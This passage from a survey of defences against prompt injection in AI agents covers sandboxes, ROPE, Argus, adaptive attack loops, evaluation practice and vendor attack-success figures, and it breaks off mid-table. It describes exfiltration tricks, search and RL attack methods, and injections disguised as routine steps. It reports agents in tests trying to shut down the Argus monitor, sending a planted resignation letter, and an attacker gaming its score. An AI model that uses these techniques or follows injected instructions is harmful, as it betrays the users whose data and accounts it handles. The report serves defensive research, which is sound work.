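### Credentials, permitted sites and sandboxes

Agents act through credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and the principle of least privilege is to grant only what the task needs. An assistant that summarises email needs access to the mailbox but not to the contracts folder. For coding agents, Willison recommends keys to test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage. Narrow credentials can't prevent every misuse. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential doesn't show which actions somebody has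 authorised. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read contracts and send email for legitimate tasks can also be tricked into emailing a contract to an attacker.

A list of permitted sites restricts where an agent can send data. It fails if an attacker can receive data at one of those sites, and Willison describes several such failures:

- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, could contact Anthropic's own servers. Researchers got it to upload the user's files there with an attacker's access key, which put them in the attacker's account.
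- The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

Anthropic used a stricter rule for web browsing in its Claude chat app. The agent could visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, which stopped it from building an address that contained stolen data. The rule made an exception for links on pages the agent had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter, and the agent spelled out private details through the links it chose. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic removed the exception.

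A sandbox is a restricted environment, such as a virtual machine, that separates an agent's programs from the rest of the computer. In August 2026 Willison endorsed Johann Rehberger's advice to run unattended coding agents in one, restrict its network access, and keep home folders and cloud credentials out of it. This protects whatever is outside the sandbox, but the agent can still damage the code it is working on, and that code may later run elsewhere.

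Logged-out browsing limits what a hijacked agent can do on websites. A browser normally stores session data that keeps the user signed in, so an agent controlling it can act as the user at a shop or bank. Meta suggests giving a web research agent a sandboxed browser without this data. The agent can then compare flights but can't book one through the user's account. It may still leak any private information in the user's request.

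### How carefully people confirm actions

Many agents ask the user before a risky action, which only helps if the user reads the question. The most detailed figures on this come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic published them to support replacing most permission prompts in its coding agent with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result.

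Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work.

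The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped just under 90%. These results don't measure how well the check resists an attacker who writes commands to fool it. Willison reports a case in which the check allowed malware to start and then blocked the agent's command to stop it.

People may pay more attention when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though no doubt often because they want something built differently. Progent seldom asks for approval, so it would at least give users less reason to approve requests without reading them.

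### ROPE

ROPE, short for "routed origin policy enforcement", blocks an action if its details come from a source that the user's request gives no authority. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, check the origins of values, as CaMeL's policies do, but they set the rules separately for each request and let the agent choose its own steps. The defence works like this:

1. Before deployment, the developer lists every tool that changes something or sends data, along with the arguments that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Each argument gets a default rule about where its value may come from.
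2. When a request arrives, a model called the router reads it, together with the list and some trusted facts about the user's account. The router identifies the sources the user named and adjusts the rules. It never reads untrusted data.
3. As the agent works, ordinary software labels each piece of text by origin, using evidence such as an email's verified sender.
4. Before a listed tool runs, the software checks that each restricted value appears in text from an origin that its rule accepts.

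Authority can come from three places: the user's request and identity, an authenticated source named in the request, and protected fields in the user's records, such as order numbers. Suppose Lily has emailed the user a link to a document, and the user asks the agent to send her a summary. The link and Lily's address pass the check because they appear in an email from her verified account. A stranger can sign an email "Lily", but the verified sender won't be her, so an address that appears only in that email fails the check.

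The value must also appear whole in a trusted text, so a mention of notevil.com doesn't authorise evil.com. Rewording the injection can't change the decision for a given value, because the software checks only the value and the trusted texts. Rewording can still influence which calls the agent attempts.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, whose 60 user tasks often require the agent to change its plan. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, ROPE reduced the attack success rate over 560 attacked cases from 49.6% to 0.3%. The share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. The agent completed only 6.7% of tasks with Progent and none with CaMeL.

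In an adaptive test, another model revised each injection against the running defence over six rounds, which barely changed ROPE's results. Attacks that spread the malicious goal over several steps succeeded 71.0% of the time against undefended GPT-4o mini and never with ROPE. Some of ROPE's developers had also built AgentDyn and the adaptive attack, so these tests were not independent.

Across all models and both benchmarks, 51 static attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its answer, which neither ROPE nor FIDES prohibits. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. The other seven exploited requests in which a sensitive value depended entirely on text an attacker could write.

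The last problem also accounts for most of the legitimate actions that ROPE blocks. Like the CaMeL policy that blocks a payment when the account number comes from an email, ROPE blocks the payment of an electricity bill if the number appears only in the bill.

The router has to be a capable model. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, and attack success rose to 5.8% when they replaced it with Gemini 3 Flash, which relaxed the default rules far more often. When the router was forbidden to relax any rule, no attacks succeeded with any model tested, but agents with the cheaper routers then completed at most 18.3% of their tasks. ROPE also depends on platforms supplying reliable evidence of who wrote what, and many do so only in part.

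### Argus

ROPE checks the arguments of known tools, but a coding agent may have a single tool that runs any command. Argus therefore checks what those commands do on the computer. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must go through to open a file or connect to a network. Stealing a file requires these operations, however the injection is worded.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test in a project folder. A model reads only this request and lists the files and sites it names, along with what the agent may do with each. The agent may then edit the project and download packages from a site the administrator has approved.

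A file in the project contains an instruction to upload the user's cloud password. When a command reads the password file, Argus marks the process, and the mark follows the data to the program that will upload it. The kernel pauses that program before it connects. Software checks whether the user's request covers the destination and, if it finds no match, has a separate language model judge the case. Argus then kills only the uploading process, so the agent can continue with the real task. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

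Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark in which an agent runs real shell commands. It has 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Argus | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
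| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% rate for GPT-5.1 includes 15 scenarios in which the agent tries to shut Argus down, all of which were blocked. The other rates in the table exclude those scenarios, and without them the rate for GPT-5.1 is 44.1%.

Argus did best when an attack required an unusual operation, such as running the attacker's program, and badly when the attack looked like normal work. Injections in files, search results and web pages still succeeded between 53% and 80% of the time on every model except Opus.

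Six scenarios were adaptive, with injections written to probe Argus's rules for authorising connections. On Sonnet 4.6, two of the six attacks succeeded without Argus and three succeeded with it. On GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2, three succeeded with or without Argus, and on Opus 4.7 the number fell from three to none with it. The extra success on Sonnet could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Argus makes an agent less safe. But on three of the four models, Argus showed no sign of helping against an attacker who knew its rules.

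Argus currently runs only on Linux, and Kashyap and colleagues say that browser agents would have to be observed at other points. Argus would probably do little to protect the email assistant, since forwarding the contracts through the user's usual mail service could look like an ordinary connection to a permitted site.

### The cost in usefulness

Strict limits make agents less useful, because people want agents that can read anything and act on it. For example, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, a feature that compiles reports from many sources. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, this removes most of what makes the agent useful. Users also remain exposed to some attacks, such as an injection in an uploaded file that distorts an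 answer.

Defenders of strict limits reply that few people need them all the time. OpenAI intends Lockdown Mode for people who handle sensitive data, and they can turn it off for a single chat. Willison also thinks that blocking an agent from sending data out limits it less than the alternatives do, because it can still read private files and untrusted text. But he adds that the setting's existence implies that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

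More selective limits interfere less with an agent's work. Argus lowered task completion by an average of 0.7 percentage points, though it let many attacks through. The objection is strongest for agents that need all three of Meta's properties and run in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions. Meta admits that such agents are hard to fit into its rule and is researching whether a supervising model could approve their actions instead, though an attacker could then try to fool that model too.

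## How defences hold up against attackers who adapt

Nearly all the low attack success rates reported for prompt changes, detectors and trained models come from static tests, in which the attacks are not adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the twelve.

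### The attack loop

All their attacks repeat four steps:

1. Propose: write one or more candidate injections.
2. Score: run the candidates against the defended system and rate the results. A plain yes or no is little help while every attempt fails, so the score usually also rewards getting closer.
3. Select: keep the most promising candidates.
4. Update: change how the next candidates are made in light of the results, and start again.

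The loop takes four forms, depending on who or what proposes the attacks. A gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which replacement tokens would make the attacker's preferred output more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it only on a jailbreak defence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) supports that view. On AgentDojo with the small model Qwen3 4B, its gradient attack succeeded about 24% of the time and a search attack about 45%. Choosing the replacement tokens at random worked about as well as following the gradient.

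In the reinforcement learning version, the attacker is a language model whose weights change as it learns what works. Nasr and colleagues used a model without safety training and gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The model had five tries per session and 32 sessions per case.

The search attack improves a pool of texts without changing the attacking model's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites earlier candidates using the agent's responses to them and a second model's ratings of the results on a scale from 1 to 10. The software keeps good candidates of different lengths and types so that the pool doesn't fill up with near-copies. The attack could make up to 800 queries to the defended system in each case.

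The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could see the user's task, the attacker's goal and a live record of the agent's reasoning and tool calls. Nobody told them which defence they faced, or whether there was one.

Nasr and colleagues considered attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see its output with the probabilities, and attackers who see only the output. They chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work on each defence. When the defence was a detector, they also gave the attack search the detector's verdict and confidence score. They assumed attackers had plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much computing it takes to break.

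### What happened to the defences

The table shows the ten prompt injection defences. The four detectors' static figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and MELON's are for Llama 3.3 70B. The static figures for StruQ and DataSentinel come from their designers' tests.

| Defence | Static attacks | Adaptive attack | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | as low as 1% | above 95% | Search |
| Sandwiching | as low as 1% | above 95% | Search |
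| StruQ | 2% or less | 100% | Reinforcement learning |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% | Search |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | Search |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | Search |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | Search |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | Search |
| DataSentinel | near zero | above 80% | Reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design | Search |

These numbers can't be used to rank the defences. Most come from 80 AgentDojo cases, but the attack on StruQ only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase. For DataSentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on a classification task that the attacker substituted for the user's, a switch the detector missed every time.

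Many of the successful injections present the attacker's action as a routine step the agent must take before finishing the user's task. Sandwiching repeats that task to the model, which doesn't help if the model treats the extra step as part of it. Detectors also have trouble with such text because it looks like ordinary office procedure. The attacks on the trained models mostly imitated messages from the system.

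At first, the search had no information about MELON's second run, which uses a neutral task, but it still found injections that happened to work only in the real run. Once it had that information, it quickly produced injections whose instructions depend on the task, so that the second run showed nothing suspicious.

Nasr and colleagues also ran the search against several models with and without each external defence, which shows how much each defence adds. The last column gives utility with Gemini 2.5 Pro when there is no attack.

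| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Meta SecAlign 70B | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 96% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 99% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 75% | 95% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 64% | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 84% | 58% |

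AgentDojo's standard static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in any of these configurations, but the search succeeded in about half to four-fifths of cases, so a perfect static score did not indicate safety. On Gemini, only PIGuard made a large difference, and it reduced the agent's utility by almost half.

In Nasr and colleagues' tests, attacks on GPT-5 Mini succeeded 75% of the time without a defence and 47% of the time with spotlighting, although their summary says that prompting defences offer no improvement over an undefended model. They ran the search only once per case and say that runs vary a lot, so a repeat would be needed to tell whether the gain is real.

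Other groups have found the same pattern with different attackers. RETA's developers, He and colleagues, compared the most successful static attack on each of several defences for Qwen3 4B with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate was 21.7% for the static attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and tested it on 13 benchmarks. Against PIGuard, a plain injection succeeded 27% of the time, while the trained attacker's first attempt succeeded 82% of the time. Against DataSentinel, the rate rose from 26% to 52%, but that detector had already lowered utility by 19 percentage points.

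### People against the search program

The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that were also used in the contest. At least one human participant succeeded in each of the 29.

The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people worked on each scenario while the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The search therefore performed about as well as a strong individual, but worse than the whole group combined.

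In the contest, even a "broken" defence could make attacks much less likely to succeed. Participants collected 69 successful injections against MELON across all models, but on one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1% without a defence. The filter Prompt Guard showed no such benefit. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger share of submissions succeeded with it than without it, probably because different people submitted different attacks.

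### Why training on fixed attacks fails to generalise

Researchers had already made this mistake with image classifiers. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that nobody notices, and the classifier will mistake a dog for a truck. An obvious remedy is to generate many altered photographs in advance and train the classifier to label them correctly. The retrained classifier handles those alterations well, but the attacker calculates a new one that fools it.

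The difference between this and a training method that works better is easy to see in symbols. Let *L*(*θ*, *x*, *a*) be the loss of a model with weights *θ* on input *x* under attack *a*, which is high when the model gets the answer wrong. Training on a fixed set of attacks *D* looks for

min over *θ* of the average of *L*(*θ*, *x*, *a*) for *a* in *D*.

The set *D* stays the same while the weights change. Robust training instead looks for

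min over *θ* of the average over *x* of [ max over *a* in *A* of *L*(*θ*, *x*, *a*) ],

where *A* is the whole range of attacks allowed. After every change to the weights, the training program searches again for the attack that now does the most damage. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, and only against the range of attacks searched during training.

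StruQ and Meta SecAlign correspond to the first formula because their training injections come in only a few fixed forms. The second formula is harder to apply to text than to images. For an image, *A* can be all changes below a certain size, but an attacker writing an email can use any wording.

OpenAI has tried a version of the second approach. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. The attacker earns a reward for a successful injection, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing its task. When the defender learns to resist one strategy, the attacker has to find another. They used several defenders because an attacker facing only one often settled on a narrow set of tricks. In a smaller experiment on direct injection, defenders trained this way became more robust than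 defenders trained against a fixed attacker, and improved faster.

Wallace and colleagues then used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6. The finished model resisted more than half the attacks in each of several groups kept out of its training, and 89% in the best group. In a separate exercise, less than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on the model succeeded. That is a good result against a strong attacker, but GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An independently developed attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

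Training a model to resist injections from one source can also make it more vulnerable to those from another. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from Anthropic, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted into the chat.

### Is such an attacker realistic?

Someone who plants an injection on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, can't read a detector's confidence score and can't try 800 versions of the injection on the same victim. Each failed attempt also gives the defender a chance to notice the attack. Damianakis and Psounis, whose attacker has advantages like these, say that their success rates do not estimate the risk in real use.

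Nasr and colleagues reply with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except a secret such as a key. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on nobody studying it may fail without warning. The principle allows a defence to rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than anyone can perform, whereas many attackers could run a cluster of graphics processors for a day. Nasr and colleagues don't count a defence as secure if that much computation can defeat it.

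The attacks also needed far fewer queries than the budget allowed. Half of the successful attacks on spotlighting with Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 14 queries, compared with 46 for PIGuard and 110 for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. An attacker doesn't need a research team either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes how ordinary coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence, worked out their hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

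An attacker can do most of this work in private, on a copy of the target, and send the victim only the finished injection. OpenAI tried this by giving GPT-Red a description and a practice simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talks to customers over Slack. GPT-Red then got the real agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item for resale at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The owner had consented to the test and anyone could message the agent, but GPT-Red did not have the real system's full design.

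Attacks developed on one model are much less useful against a different one. Hofer and colleagues took gradient-based injections that worked on Qwen3 4B and tried them on other companies' models. Fewer than 2% succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini or Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker who wants to break a commercial model therefore needs access to that model, and can usually get it by opening an account.

Not knowing the user's request hinders attackers more. Hofer and colleagues also searched for injections meant to work whatever the user asks. Against GPT-5, these succeeded in 4.7% of runs, and at least one of four separately developed injections worked in 30% of task pairs. None worked in the travel setting, which the search had not included.

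Nasr and colleagues' figures show that a capable attacker can get past these defences, but they are weak evidence of how likely the next malicious email is to succeed. That weakness in the defences matters more to a company with millions of users than to one person, because an attacker can spend weeks on a single injection and then send it to every user.

### Stronger attackers against the models of 2026

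The models in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones resist attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the attacks collected from a large public contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether this meant the problem was solved.

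Eight teams of two AI agents work on the same injection in parallel. The agents can see the best candidates so far and leave notes for their teammates. Each team starts with a different strategy that has worked before, and the teams may test up to 320 candidates in total. The target is an agent with tools from two unrelated areas. The attackers try to make it carry out one particular tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a health measurement while the user is booking a tutor.

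The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The Gemini models ran without Google's external protections.

| Target | Attacker Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 tries | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
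| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon appeared to resist every attack until Kurakin and colleagues attacked it with an equally strong model. Results from tests that use only last year's attacker may therefore be out of date by the time a product is released. The three open-weight models offered almost no resistance to any attacker, although they do well on ordinary capability tests.

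The harmless goals probably make these rates higher than they would be for theft or sabotage. Kurakin and colleagues chose them to measure whether a model follows instructions in data, not whether it recognises a dangerous action. They add that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking calls to do something harmful. In a small test with AgentDojo's malicious goals, an attacker limited to 25 queries succeeded in 6 of 80 cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's protections switched on. The goals, query limit, protections and attacking model all differed from the main experiment, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the lower rate.

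### Nine configurations and an output filter

One simple defence survived a long adaptive attack, though on a much narrower problem. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, into the system prompt of a chatbot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets by sending messages as a user, which makes this direct prompt injection. The attacking model sent ten messages per round, kept the best five and rewrote them. It sent more than 20,000 messages across nine configurations, one of which had no defence.

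Deep and colleagues scored each reply from 0 to 1, adding 0.3 for each secret it revealed and smaller amounts for the bot's name and phrases from the system prompt. They called a score of 0.9 or more a critical leak.

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| Pattern matching and a classifier on the user's message | 39 |
| Rules in the system prompt against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
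| A system prompt that declares its own priority | 247 |
| Sandwiching with security rules | 277 |
| All of the above together | None in 500 |
| Output filter, alone or with all of the above | None in 500 |

The output filter is ordinary software that blocks any reply containing a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested it in six runs of 500 rounds, three on its own and three with the other defences, and recorded no leaks. They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs at 5,000 attacks per run would make 30,000.

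They conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. This is true of the individual defences, but the combination without an output filter did better. It leaked 23 times in 5,000 attacks, and the highest score was 0.1, too low for the leak to have included even one of the secrets.

The filter's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter and the program that counts leaks both look for exact pieces of the system prompt. If the chatbot had spelled out a secret letter by letter or encoded it, the filter would have let it through and the count would still have been zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both miss encoded and reworded leaks. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells the kind of testing that the paper recommends.

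Even with a better filter of this kind, a developer would have to specify in advance what to look for. That is possible for an access token, which is a fixed string that should never appear in a reply, but not for most harmful actions. In the inbox example, the call that forwards the contracts folder contains no forbidden text, and the harm happens when the tool runs, before the agent writes any reply that an output filter could check. A developer can use such a filter as a backstop for passwords and keys, but should preferably keep these secrets out of the prompt, as Deep and colleagues also advise.

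### What a good evaluation requires

An experiment can show that a defence is broken but can't prove that it is secure. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to show that they tried as hard as they could to break their own defence and failed. The attacker in these tests should know how the defence works. Running a well-known attack program with its usual settings does not count, because nobody has adapted it to the defence.

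A report on a defence test should state how many attempts the attacker had and how the success rate grew with them. In the experiment by Deep and colleagues, only 0.4% of attacks against sandwiching had caused leaks after 25 rounds, and none of the leaks were serious. The defence failed completely at round 277, which a test that stopped at round 25 would have missed.

An evaluation should also report how many different techniques the attacker tried. A search that finds one reliable technique tends to keep using it, so the resulting success rate doesn't measure how well the defence resists the others. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's tests, in which Gemini 3.8 Flash held out against a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, which involved imitating the structure of a conversation. They propose reporting the share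 of known techniques that succeed at least once. This measure covers only the techniques on a list, so it can't reveal a weakness to a new one.

Evaluations should test defences on more than one benchmark, since *PIArena* (2026) found that defences that work well on one often fail on others. They should also run the same attack on the same model without the defence. Otherwise, a reader might credit Prompt Guard with GPT-5 Mini's resistance, although the search succeeded 75% of the time with or without that detector. Evaluations should report utility and the rate of false alarms alongside these results.

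Researchers should check reported attack successes by hand or with ordinary code. One of Nasr and colleagues' attackers learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it, which doesn't show that the attack hijacked the model. In Hofer and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3 4B, only about half the attacks that a judging model marked as successful had worked.

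System-level defences need test cases designed to suit them. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because these fix their plan before reading any untrusted text, so most of the selected attacks were bound to fail. They suggest using tasks in which the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Narisetty and colleagues point out that an attack on such a defence also has to cause harm without breaking the defence's policy.

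Finally, people as well as programs should attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues advise academics to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, and to release them in a form that outsiders can easily try. They want companies to give human testers full details of the defences, which participants in the researchers' own contest did not have.

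## What companies deploy and the success rates they report

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer agents that read untrusted data and act on it. All three combine several of the defences described so far, training their models to resist injections and putting further checks around the models. They also attack their own systems and use the results to improve them. But they differ widely in how much they publish about the attacks that still succeed.

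### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

In agent mode, OpenAI's Atlas browser reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, and it can use sites where the user is signed in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for injections that would hijack this agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The search and the repairs form a loop:

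1. The attacking model drafts an injection.
2. It sends the draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as though the agent had come across the text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacking model revises the draft and tries again, several times over, before it commits to a final version.
5. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that the current version fails to resist. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other protections around the model.

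The record in step three gives OpenAI an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning. It also helps the attacking model with goals that take many steps. In OpenAI's example, an email instructs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while working on the task and sends the letter. The attacking model also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

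By December 2025 OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent retrained in this way. The announcement contains no success rate from before or after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

OpenAI has since published more numbers, but they describe its models rather than Atlas. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used GPT-Red or its forerunners in training every production model since GPT-5.3. They tested GPT-Red on a copy of an earlier red-teaming contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It found a working injection in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version of GPT-Red also discovered a form of direct injection that imitates the model's reasoning. Its success rate reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1, but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Sol scores above 97% on several of OpenAI's tests of indirect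 injection through web pages and developer tools.

### Anthropic's training and its two checks

Anthropic also trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning, putting injections into simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the new model's abilities and safety, describes two further defences. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction, and a classifier blocks dangerous tool calls. Claude Code uses both in auto mode, the setting in which it checks commands itself instead of asking the user.

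In the inbox example, a probe would examine the stranger's email, and the classifier would examine the call that forwards the contracts folder. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If the probes miss one injection in five, the classifier misses one harmful call in ten, and the misses are unrelated, only 2% of injections that fool the model get past both. Assuming unrelated misses is optimistic, because an injection worded as routine office procedure might look harmless to the probe and also make the resulting call look legitimate to the classifier.

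An earlier product shows that extra safeguards can also add very little protection. In late 2025 Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded against the model alone and 7.6% succeeded with the extension's original safeguards. A new set of safeguards cut the rate to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

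### Google's protections for Gemini

Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini describes a set of adaptive attacks that Google runs continuously against successive versions of the model. Google then trains Gemini on such attacks. It has also added separate safeguards around the model that classify incoming text, remove suspicious links, and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions before they are taken.

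Kurakin and colleagues report the most informative recent attack success rates for Gemini, but they attacked the models mostly without these outer protections. Their small test with the protections on used Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older and weaker model, so their results don't show how often an attack would succeed against Gemini 4 in a finished product.

### Anthropic's figures for coding, computer use and browsing

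Anthropic reports separate rates for writing code, operating a computer through its graphical interface, and browsing the web. The July 2026 card for Opus 5 compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded while the models used extended reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
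|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browser, 129 scenarios | 10 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 3.70% | 0% |

Coding and computer use have only the probes as safeguards. Browsing also has the action classifier, which may be why its attack success rates fall so much further. On Opus 4.8, the two safeguards together reduced successful browser attacks from about 400 to one.

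Most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 comes from the model itself, since attack success rates without safeguards also fell by a factor of eight or more. But a more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant. Without safeguards, 29.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger than Opus 5 in several areas, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5, a less capable model.

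Extended reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. It made Opus 4.8 more resistant in coding, where 17.44% of attacks succeeded without it, but less resistant in the browser, where turning it off lowered the success rate from 31.5% to 17.8%.

None of the 1,290 attack attempts on Opus 5 in the browser test succeeded. This result attracted the most attention, and The Decoder reported it as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, and attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario once, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to ten attempts, with 95% confidence. If all the attempts were independent, the true success rate per attempt would be below about 0.23% at the same confidence level.

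The age of the attacks is a more serious limitation. The July card calls the browser test adaptive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a later version with 110 scenarios, whose attacks came from testing against Opus 4.7. Anthropic then applied those attacks to the newer models. For these models the test is closer to a static one, so it can't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone who spent a week attacking the current product.

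The coding attacker, a program called Shade, has the same limitation. The security firm Gray Swan built Shade, trained it on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged against the new ones. Shade is therefore unusually well tuned to the scenarios but not to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, by contrast, Gray Swan optimised the attacker directly against the test cases.

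Claude Cowork, the agent in which Anthropic ran the test, always has the probes on, so the rates without browser safeguards don't describe a product that anyone can use. A user who has not switched on auto mode has the probes but not the action classifier, and the table has no rate for that combination.

### When an older model answers

Anthropic's September card reports results for Fable 5.1 and retests of several other models, all with thinking on. Each cell lists the rate without safeguards, then the rate with them.

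| Test | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
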